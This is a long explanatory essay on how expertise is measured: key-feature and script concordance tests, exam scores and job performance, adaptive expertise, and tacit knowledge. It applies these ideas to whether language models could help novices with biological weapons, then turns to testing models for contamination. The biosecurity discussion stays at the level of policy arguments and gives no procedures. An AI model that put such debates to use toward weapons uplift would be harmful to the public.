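Key-feature problems ask only about the critical decisions in a case. If a patient has a fever and a new heart murmur, the key step is to take blood for testing before starting antibiotics, because the drugs may make it impossible to find out which bacteria are responsible. Candidates get the mark for that step, no matter how many other sensible questions they would have asked. Because the cases are short, an exam can also fit in many more per hour, which is the best available remedy for case specificity. Norman argues that counting successes on many short problems is easier to defend than studying someone's reasoning closely on a few, since good doctors reach the same answer by different routes. However, Norman and colleagues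 found a reliability of only 0.54 to 0.58 in the Canadian exams they analyzed, which used key-feature problems. Reliability was highest with two or three questions per case.

The script concordance test is for situations in which experts themselves are unsure. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe it as a test of how people interpret data. Each item gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and one new piece of information. The candidate says how the new information changes things, on a scale from −2 to +2. Here is an invented example:

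*A 60-year-old woman is suddenly short of breath. You are thinking of a blood clot in the lung. You then find that neither of her legs is swollen. A clot is now: much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1), much more likely (+2).*

Such clots usually start in the legs, but plenty of patients have no swelling, so reasonable doctors could differ. The examiners give the item to a panel of experts, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. With a panel of ten, the marks might come out like this:

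| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

The item is hard to pass by recall alone because no textbook prints the answer "−1." But a candidate who answers 0 to everything gets half a mark here without knowing anything about lungs. The key is also only as accurate as the panel's judgment. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a 2026 study whose key came from 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not with an outside standard. If three of ten experts are wrong, a candidate who gives the same wrong answer still gets half a mark.

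### Knowledge scores and patients

Even so, researchers who followed people up found that ordinary knowledge exams were of some use. Lindenfeld gave 94 emergency-medicine doctors, trainees and final-year students a 199-question multiple-choice test and four simulated patients. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.67, far higher than one case usually correlates with another. Part of that probably comes from mixing students with trained doctors, who would tend to do better on both. A long test also raises the correlation by averaging out the unevenness from question to question.

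Exam scores are also associated with performance at the "does" level years later. In Quebec, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed newly licensed family doctors into practice. Those with higher licensing scores sent more women for breast screening and prescribed fewer unsuitable drugs to elderly patients. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks in British postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action. It also describes a 2014 American study by Norcini and colleagues, which found that among doctors who had trained abroad, lower licensing scores were associated with more patient deaths a decade later.

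The differences are usually modest. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews a study that divided specialists into quarters by exam score and measured how often their diabetic patients got three recommended checks, on blood sugar, cholesterol and eyes. Patients of the top quarter were 17% more likely to get all three. Yet doctors who scored above 600 on the exam managed all three only 40% of the time. These doctors very likely knew about the eye check, but they also had to remember to order it for every patient and get the patient to go.

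A modest link between test scores and performance can still be a large share of the strongest link possible. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), which used the US licensing exam, attributes about 5% of the variation in hospital patients' risk of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. Even a perfect test of doctors could therefore explain only about 5% of that variation.

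These studies are imperfect evidence about the effect of knowing facts, because scores on modern licensing exams mix "knows" with "knows how," and perhaps more. The exams include many questions about written patient cases, and some have had a section with actors playing patients. Hiring research separates knowledge from practical skill more cleanly.

### Knowledge tests and work samples

Employers can test an applicant's knowledge of the job, or they can set a work sample, which is a piece of the job itself, such as repairing a motor. The work sample sounds like the obviously better choice. In 1998 Frank Schmidt (not the Henk Schmidt of the recall studies) and John Hunter combined decades of research on how well each method predicts job performance, and work samples did come out on top, though not by much. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity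 in personnel selection*, revised the figures. Hudson's *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, a white paper from a company that sells such tests, sets the two rankings side by side:

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |

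The figures fell because of a statistical correction. A company can only observe the job performance of people it hired. If it hired the high scorers, their scores are bunched together, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers use a formula to correct for this. If the correlation among employees is 0.30 and the applicants' scores were spread 1.5 times as widely, the usual formula raises the correlation to about 0.43.

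The correction is right only if the bunching happened. In many studies, researchers tested people who already worked at the company and hadn't been hired because of their scores, so there was little bunching to correct for. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews applied large corrections to those studies anyway. If the example were one of these studies, the true figure would be near 0.30.

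With the new figures, job knowledge tests predict performance slightly better than work samples do, the reverse of the 1998 order. The gap is small in both columns, and a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, urges employers to look at how much results vary between studies as well as at the average. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, someone in the top half on a knowledge test has about a 63% chance of being in the top half at work, compared with about 61% for a work sample, a difference too small to matter in practice.

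Case specificity may be part of the reason. A work sample usually consists of one task or a few, so like a test with a single patient, it is a poor guide to how someone would do on other tasks. A knowledge test can cover the whole job in an hour. This research also mostly measures job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are rough.

### What the scores depend on

For people, a knowledge score is fairly good evidence of ability. An employer or licensing board that picks high scorers will get better workers on average than one that picks at random. The score is much weaker evidence about an individual, since more than a third of those who score in the top half on a knowledge test will be in the bottom half for job performance. It is weaker still as evidence of whether that person can handle a particular case.

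A correlation between factual knowledge and performance doesn't show that the facts produce the performance. Norman warns that experts know more of everything in their field, so almost any kind of knowledge will correlate with expertise whether or not experts use it. Suppose that performance depends only on practice and correlates with it at 0.6, and that people who practice more also pick up more facts, with a correlation of 0.7. Factual knowledge will then correlate with performance at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, even though it doesn't improve performance. Sackett and colleagues give about the same correlation for job knowledge.

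Knowing the facts almost certainly helps to some degree. Norman describes an experiment by Woods in which one group learned how likely each symptom was in several diseases, and another learned why the diseases cause those symptoms. Both groups diagnosed equally well at first, but a week later the group that had learned the causes did about 10% better. Since the experimenters decided who learned what, a difference in practice can't explain the result. Knowledge can therefore improve performance, at least when it explains how the facts are connected. The hiring studies can't show how much of the 0.40 comes from knowledge itself and how much comes from the practice that usually accompanies it.

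People usually gain factual knowledge and practical experience together, as the biology students did through their lab courses, so for most purposes nobody needs to separate the two. The correlations between exam scores and performance depend on this way of learning. Candidates who had memorized a bank of exam questions but never met a patient would weaken them, which is why examiners treat such candidates as a threat to the exam. The follow-up studies include hardly any of these candidates, since their subjects had all trained and gone on to practice. The studies therefore don't show how well a high score on a licensing exam predicts the performance of a person or language model whose knowledge came only from text.

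## What happens when experts meet a case unlike any they have seen?

Most of a doctor's patients have something the doctor has treated before, so the studies of exam scores mainly show who does well at familiar work. Two people who are equally good at familiar work may perform very differently on an unfamiliar case.

### Routine and adaptive experts

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts are fast and accurate and hardly have to think about each step, but their skill works only while the materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts are also efficient, and they understand why the method works, so they can change it when conditions change.

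An amateur gardener with an automatic greenhouse can grow perfect African violets for years without learning what the plants need. A farmer who has grown rice outdoors, through odd weather and plant disease, has had to learn what rice needs. Both get good results when conditions are normal.

Hatano and Inagaki counted someone as understanding a method if they could explain why it works, or at least tell sensible variations from bad ones or adapt the method to new circumstances. The explanation is probably the weakest evidence of the three, since a student can memorize it along with the method.

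They also suggested, while admitting that the evidence was scanty, that people are more likely to become adaptive if the material they work with varies naturally, if little depends on the result, so that they feel free to experiment, and if the people around them value understanding over speed. By this reasoning, a student who runs PCR from a ready-made kit on standard samples has little reason to learn what each ingredient does, while someone who has had to get the reaction to work on difficult specimens has probably learned it.

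### Changing the rules

If routine experts depend on fixed conditions, changing the rules of a game should hurt them. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tried this with bridge in 1989. Experts and novices played against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected how the game looked, and others affected its underlying structure. (Renaming the suits would be a surface change, while changing who leads the next trick would be a deep one.)

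*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that the surface changes caused more trouble for the novices and the deep changes more for the experts. Under the new rules, the experts lost more of their advantage but still won more often than the novices.

Experts sometimes do worse than novices. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, cites a study of accountants who had just read about a tax rule that disallowed some standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the rule correctly.

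Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. This objection seems fair for bridge but less convincing for the accountants, because tax law changes all the time and keeping up with it is part of their job.

### A good answer that hides a better one

To avoid this problem, Bilalić and colleagues kept the normal rules of chess and looked for inflexibility within the game. They borrowed the idea from Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 asked people to measure out water using three jugs. His first five problems all had the same long solution. The next ones could be solved either that way or by a shortcut. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, the long method is 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, and the shortcut is 23 − 3. More than 80% of people kept using the long method. When Luchins then set a problem that only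 the shortcut would solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the practice problems. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position that White could win in five moves with a smothered mate, a famous trick that players learn early. Because the players already knew this solution, they needed no practice problems to learn it. A less familiar idea won in three moves, and the players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Twelve other experts saw both solutions and guessed, for most of the skill levels tested, how many players would find the shorter one.

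| Level | Found the shorter win | Experts' guess |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | – |
| International masters | 50% | 86% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% |

The players who missed the shorter win were capable of finding it, since all of them did when the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Laziness doesn't explain the failures either. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something better, and those who failed looked for about as long as those who succeeded, typically less than ten seconds. They already had an answer that worked, so they had no sign that they should keep looking.

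To measure how much the trick hurt performance, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players only the version without it. Club players three standard deviations below the international masters did about as well on that version (63%) as the international masters had done with the trick on the board. A player that much weaker normally has no chance against the stronger one. A second experiment, with four more ordinary positions, gave a similar estimate.

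The strongest players were the least affected, which is evidence against the popular idea that people become more rigid as they become more expert. They might simply have known the rarer solution better, and in the second experiment some of them did see it immediately. But even when they saw the familiar move first, international masters and grandmasters still found the better one 11 times out of 12, compared with 13 out of 24 for masters and 11 out of 32 for candidate masters.

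A third experiment comes closer to a truly unfamiliar case. Twelve players who specialized in one opening saw three positions in turn. In the first, the standard plan worked. In the second, one detail made the plan a mistake, as all twelve knew. The third position kept that detail, but other small changes cancelled its effect, so the plan was right again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players had considered the right plan and rejected it. They knew the detail usually ruled the plan out but apparently didn't check whether the reason still applied, which is how a routine expert would behave.

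### Experts outside their own area

All of these chess players were working in a field they knew. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, studied what happens when experts know how to do a kind of work but don't know the subject. He asked participants to think aloud while designing a study of what people taste in Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a store brand. The participants were nine undergraduates, three graduate students, three psychologists with at least ten years' experience of designing experiments on other subjects, and four with at least ten years' experience of research on the senses.

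The undergraduates spent an average of five minutes on the problem and came up with one design. The outside psychologists spent 13 minutes and came up with three, nearly as many as the sensory specialists. Many of the undergraduates thought of a television commercial in which people compared colas, but the commercial was about which cola people prefer, not what they taste. One of the outside psychologists had recently studied how people perceive highways and saw that the same technique could map how people perceive soft drinks. This is the sorting by principle that physics experts do, applied to a subject new to the psychologist.

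The outsiders also imagined running the experiment to look for flaws. One realized that the first drink might affect how the second tasted, but didn't know whether the tasters should eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral in between. The sensory specialists rarely needed to do this. Two of them first questioned whether the company's problem had anything to do with taste.

Schraagen reported in the journal version, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), that the outsiders' designs were considerably worse than the specialists', even though the outsiders reasoned in much the same way. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) describe the outsiders' designs as perfectly logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. The graders who noticed these weaknesses were sensory specialists themselves,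 and a reader without that background might well have been impressed by the designs.

Schunn and Anderson studied which skills carry over between areas of psychology. They chose a question that specialists had not settled: why people remember things better when they spread out their study sessions. Four memory researchers, six psychologists from other areas and 30 undergraduates tested two possible explanations by designing experiments on a computer, which produced realistic results.

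A good deal of skill at experimenting carries over to an unfamiliar case. All ten psychologists used the two explanations to plan their experiments. Only 64% of the undergraduates with higher math scores, and 6% of the other undergraduates, even mentioned the explanations while planning. More than a third of the undergraduates, but none of the psychologists, justified a conclusion entirely by opinion, without citing any of their results.

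Knowledge of how memory experiments tend to turn out didn't carry over. The memory researchers were more likely to check whether the effect depended on the type of memory test, which it did. All four correctly rejected one of the explanations, while a much smaller share of the other participants did. Because the groups were so small, Schunn and Anderson used a much looser statistical standard than usual for some comparisons. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single difference.

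Skills also carry over less well between more distant fields. Schunn and Anderson describe a 1983 study by James Voss and colleagues, who asked people how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Like the Soviet specialists, political scientists who specialized in other regions took time to define the problem. Chemistry professors immediately listed many concrete proposals and did no better than undergraduates.

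### When can an expert trust a hunch?

Experts often have strong intuitions about unfamiliar cases. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who had long studied experts with excellent intuition, were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that an intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those regularities, which in practice means seeing plenty of cases with feedback.

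Nurses in intensive care units for newborns seem to meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers worked out which signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The babies' condition depends on whether they are infected, and later tests and the babies' progress show the nurses whether they were right.

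Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence is therefore not a sign that either condition holds.

Only some laboratory troubleshooting problems meet the conditions. PCR is fairly regular, the result comes within hours, and a control helps separate one cause from another. Someone who runs it every week can probably trust a hunch about a common failure. But a student who replaces all the ingredients at once and gets a bright band still doesn't know which one was bad. Feedback is worse in procedures that last for weeks, because many steps come between a mistake and its result. It is worse still with living cells, which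 vary in ways that nobody fully controls.

A novel case fails the second condition by definition, however regular the chemistry is, because the expert has had no chance to learn from cases like it. The expert's hunch may still be a good guide to what to try next, but it doesn't justify skipping the experiment.

### Four grades of novelty

The cases so far were unfamiliar to very different degrees. A tester can grade a problem by finding the closest example that the solver is likely to know and asking what would happen if the solver copied its solution. Here are four versions of the failed PCR:

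- *New surface.* Copying works, although the problem looks different. In place of a gel, the student has a machine that tracks the copying by measuring light, and every tube gives a flat line, including the control. The cause is still probably something that all the tubes share.
- *New combination of known parts.* No single example is enough, but the solver can put an answer together from several, and everything the solver knows still holds. A specimen has very little DNA and also contains something that blocks the enzyme. Diluting the specimen is a common remedy for a blocker, but here it would leave too little DNA to copy. The student has to find a way of removing the blocker that keeps the DNA.
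- *Changed rule.* Copying fails because something the usual solution depends on is no longer true. The student has a new enzyme that heat destroys, adds it once at the start as usual, and gets a blank gel. Anyone who understands what the enzyme does in each round can work out that it needs replacing after every heating.
- *No known method.* Nothing that specialists know will solve the problem, even with adjustments. In 1980, nobody had a practical way to make a billion copies of a chosen stretch of DNA in a tube. The solution was PCR itself.

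New surface details don't make a problem strictly novel, since the solver can still match it to a known example by looking at the right features. For the other grades, whether a problem is novel depends on what the solver knows. For example, the first PCR users had to add fresh enzyme in every round, so a solver who has read about PCR's history can recall the answer to the changed-rule problem.

Being unanswered also isn't enough to put a question in the top grade. The cause of the memory effect in Schunn and Anderson's study was unknown, but psychologists had standard methods for investigating it, so for them the problem was a new combination of known parts.

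Human experts handle new surface features well, although Hardiman and colleagues found that physics experts made some errors when those features pointed to the wrong principle. It is reasonable to expect a model with expert ability to get nearly all such questions right. New combinations are harder. Specialists usually cope with them in their own area, but Schraagen's results with outsiders show that ten years of experience in a neighboring field may not be enough. The fair comparison for a model is therefore with specialists in exactly that kind of problem, not biologists in general.

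Many good experts fail when the rules change. The accountants did worse than novices, and eight of the twelve chess specialists failed even though the rules of chess were the same and only the reason for rejecting a plan had changed. A model that gets half of such questions wrong may still be as good as most of the people it would replace. When no method is known, almost everyone fails. Molecular biologists had known about the main ingredients of PCR for years before anyone made it work. Solving a problem like that would have been strong evidence of a model's ability, but a failure would have been no worse than the result of nearly every expert in the field.

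## How much practical skill is missing from the written record?

The first PCR users had to add fresh enzyme in every cycle, and a model can know this because somebody wrote it down. But it may lack biologists' tacit knowledge, the know-how that they have never written down or would find hard to put into words.

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. One of his examples, which Chuma and colleagues retell, is that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how they do it. As Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell." A witness can build a likeness from a police kit of drawn noses and mouths, but only by matching the drawings against a memory they couldn't have described.

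Polanyi also gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over steers toward that side, and for a given lean, the turn must be sharper at lower speeds. The radius of the turn is v²/(g × tan θ), where v is the speed, g is gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 meters at 5 meters per second and about 7 meters at half that speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this formula, and someone could answer every exam question about it and still fall off.

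### Copying a laser

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in a case where success was easy to judge. Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody he had spoken to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

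In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the articles left out. The laser needs a very short pulse of electricity, because a longer one lets an arc form in the gas. A heavy capacitor supplies the pulse, and the longer the wire from it to the laser, the more slowly the current rises. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long a wire should be, so people who worked from it naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode.

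Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that they had to be cut very precisely, and found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought a conversation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

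Some gaps were deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. One scientist admitted to always telling the truth but not the whole truth. But often the builders themselves didn't know what mattered, and one had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

In two cases, people told Collins they had tried to learn to build the laser from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Both attempts failed. A language model advising a novice is in much the same position as those intermediaries, though two anecdotes are weak evidence, and a model may have read accounts by many builders.

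Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument. The field was so new that scientists hadn't learned its know-how during their training. He also didn't claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. With an old, common technique such as PCR, much less know-how should be missing from the written record, because huge numbers of people have run into the usual problems and many have written about them.

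### What a model could learn from text

In a 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he called relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because they keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or haven't noticed that it matters. The length of the laser's wire was knowledge of this kind until someone explained it in a magazine, which may now be in a model's training data. Even without the magazine, a model could infer that the wire should be short from the textbook facts that the pulse must be short and that long wires slow it down. That inference takes reasoning as well as recall.

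Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. A machine can balance a bicycle using a formula, but people can't calculate fast enough to do so. A model can tell a student to press the plunger of a pipette (a precise dropper for small amounts of liquid) slowly and smoothly, but the student still has to learn the movement through practice. If a robot does the pipetting, someone can write down the speed as a number, so this kind of knowledge matters much less.

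Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. For example, a cyclist riding in traffic has to know what drivers in that city expect, and those expectations change without anyone announcing it. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins thinks that this knowledge is located in society, that individuals draw on it, and that it lets people act in ways machines can't. Language models have since learned a great deal about social conventions from text, so Collins probably underestimated how much of this knowledge is preserved in writing. But a model can't know one laboratory's unwritten habits, such as which incubator everyone avoids, until someone tells it.

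### Fluent talk without the ability to do the work

Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. He couldn't do their mathematics or build a detector, but he could follow their arguments and join in. He and his colleague Robert Evans called this interactional expertise, meaning the ability to discuss a field fluently without being able to do its work.

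In a 2006 test, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions about the field. Another physicist in the field answered them, and so did Collins, who is not a physicist. Nine gravitational-wave researchers then compared the two sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

If three in ten such judges could spot the physicist, the chance that none of nine would do so is only about 4%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that these answers were hard to tell apart, but weaker evidence about interactional expertise in general, because the test had only one sociologist, one physicist and seven questions.

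Other experiments by the same group suggest that this fluency comes from immersion in a community's talk. Color-blind people did well at passing for people with normal color vision in written exchanges, but people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, were much easier to catch when they pretended to have it. Color-blind people have heard others talk about color all their lives, while most people rarely hear anyone discuss what perfect pitch is like. A language model has been exposed to more written discussion by experts than Collins heard from the physicists, though it couldn't ask them questions as it learned.

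Collins was doing more than recall, since he had to understand questions he hadn't seen before and work out sensible answers. But he lacked the practical skill to build a detector. A model that matches specialists on written questions may have the same kind of ability, and harder written questions won't necessarily reveal the difference. Expert grading doesn't solve the problem either, because the judges in 2006 were experts. A tester would have to give the model some of the field's actual work, such as a calculation, a data set to analyze or an experiment, and then check the result.

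Interactional expertise may still be enough to make a model dangerous. A novice who can do the physical work may need an adviser more than a second experimenter, and good managers of scientific projects often can't do the work they direct. The failed go-betweens in the laser study are one reason for doubt. Another is that the adviser depends on what the novice reports, and a novice who doesn't know that the control matters may describe a blank gel at length without mentioning the control.

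### The case that know-how is a real barrier

Sociologists of science have applied these ideas to weapons since the 1990s. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. The written records would survive, but anyone starting again would have to rediscover much of what the documents left out.

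Their historical evidence begins with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Many physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the nuclear material, according to the study as reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). The first staffing plan allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, but within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical matters that had looked simple turned out not to be.

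MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories and looked at how other countries got the bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet and British programs both tried to reproduce that design, but their work was closer to reinvention than to copying.

Documents didn't make the work easy, but we can't tell from this history how much of the difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge. Los Alamos also had to discover facts that nobody yet knew, and the Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce the material. Every program that MacKenzie describes as reinventing the bomb eventually succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that later programs gain from knowing how hard the task is, that relevant know-how can come from civilian nuclear power, and that there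 might be a simpler route to a crude weapon.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, makes a similar case about biology. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that having the information and the experts did not guarantee success. Her later book of the same name compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. It draws on interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programs.

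Philip Egert's review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) highlights her examples of knowledge that was hard to transfer. The American and Soviet programs suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites, even though they could move the documents too. Ouagrham-Gormley also points to a published virology experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was reported in eight pages. She has since extended the argument to AI. George Mason University (2024) summarizes her view that new tools don't remove the barrier, because using them takes new kinds of expertise.

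Aum Shinrikyo is the most commonly cited case. Olvera notes in *Tacit Knowledge* that the cult had an estimated billion dollars and a team of specialists, yet one of its biological attacks harmed nobody. A commenter on the essay who has worked with DNA blamed this on freakish incompetence that others might not repeat.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself describes how these programs also suffered from secrecy, shortages, political interference and bad management, so nobody can tell from five cases how much harm the lack of know-how did by itself. The cases also predate language models. If a program failed because its members didn't know something that another laboratory had already published, they might have learned it from a good model. The Soviet program, despite its inefficiency, produced biological weapons on an enormous scale.

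### The case that the barrier is overrated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate how much protection tacit knowledge provides. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an explainer about the paper, they define the term so that knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words. They then break the supposedly tacit part of a technical project into separate abilities and argue that a model could give spoken or written guidance on each.

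Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and relied heavily on the internet. His notes show him choosing between alternatives and repeatedly solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

The Norwegian case refutes the claim that a technically demanding project always requires formal training or a teacher. It can't show how often people succeed without them, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who had succeeded, and those who gave up left no such record. He was also working with chemicals, which are more predictable than living things. The conversations with the models show that the models could give accurate guidance, but they don't show whether a novice could carry it out.

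SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, made a more detailed case in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, object that people use one term for everything from holding a pipette to solving a problem nobody has documented. They arrange laboratory skills on a spectrum by how long each takes to learn. With examples from PCR added, it looks like this:

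| Skill | Example | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Loading a gel | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure | Doing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Seeing that a blank control points to a shared cause | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting the settings for a different machine | Months to years |
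| Diagnosing undocumented failures | The odd specimen | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

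Basic technique sounds much harder in Olvera's essay, where students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before their pipetting works. The two accounts are compatible, since a student could make fifty attempts in a day or two.

The learning times are based on the SecureBio scientists' combined experience of about sixty years, not on a study that timed novices. The numbers of students show that many people can learn basic skills, but most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The argument depends mostly on the claim that basic skills are enough for the simplest route. That claim is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details that would support it are dangerous to publish.

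If the claim is right, novices can learn the basic skills without a model, so any uplift would have to come from faster learning or from something else they lack, such as help choosing a procedure or diagnosing a failure.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute concerns how errors add up. Olvera stresses that difficulties arise at every step and affect one another, while Jia and colleagues say many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Suppose a procedure has twenty steps and a novice has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting through all twenty without a mistake is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the novice notices each failure immediately and can try each step up to three times, the chance of completing the procedure rises to 98%.

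This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who doesn't know that the laser's wire is too long will fail every time, however carefully they work. So a novice's chance of success may depend less on manual skill than on noticing failures and understanding their causes. Troubleshooting questions are meant to test these abilities, but they describe the failure to the solver, so they may not test whether the solver would have noticed it.

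The two sides are also partly talking about different tasks. SecureBio's spectrum covers work at a laboratory bench, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied whole weapons programs, in which many people had to make many stages fit together. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article from Georgetown University, also argues that assessments underrate this integration. Basic bench skills could therefore be easy to learn while complete programs remain hard, so evidence about how hard one is doesn't settle how hard the other is.

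People can also easily blame tacit knowledge for failures that have a simpler cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice.

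## How can a tester tell whether a language model recalled an answer or worked it out?

A specialist can find the mistake in the transcript when a model gives wrong advice, as the models in the 2025 laboratory trial often did. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because a model that remembers it and a model that works it out may write the same words. Many models now write out their reasoning first, which helps a little, but a model can also write a plausible derivation of an answer it remembered. So testers usually change the question or hide part of it, then check how the score changes.

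The pulley problem from the physics studies can show what these changes do. The 80 kg man sinks 7 meters as the 60 kg block rises, and he lands at about 4.5 meters per second. A model that gives this answer may have worked it out by comparing the energy at the start and the end, or the same problem and its answer may have been in its training data.

### Has the model seen the question before?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Anyone who has the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. Outside testers rarely have it, so many test makers add a canary string, a sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can use the string to filter out the files before training. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on a copy of the files.

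SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* recommends canary strings and holdout sets of questions that the test makers keep private. If a model got 85% on the public questions and 65% on equally hard private ones, leaked answers would be the likely reason.

A search for shared words won't find a question that someone has translated or paraphrased, and a student who copies a question into a forum will probably leave out the canary string. Private questions avoid both problems. They can rule out that a model memorized the test but, like the other checks, can't rule out that it recalled the answer from other writing in the field. For example, a tester could write a new question about a blank gel with a blank control and show it to nobody, and the answer would still be in standard troubleshooting guides.

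Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six leading models from late 2025 write new medical exam questions. The same models judged the questions and threw out faulty ones until each model had 50 good ones. The researchers then compared all 300 with public question sets, looking for shared runs of ten words, and found no copies. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, so they don't need to have seen an exam to do well on it. But the models wrote the questions from what they had learned, and many may describe familiar illnesses in familiar ways.

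Doctors answered 90 of the questions and got 85.6% right, compared with 94.4% for the six models together. The difference could be due to chance. The scoring also favored the models, since a question counted as right if as few as three of the six answered it correctly.

### Changing the numbers

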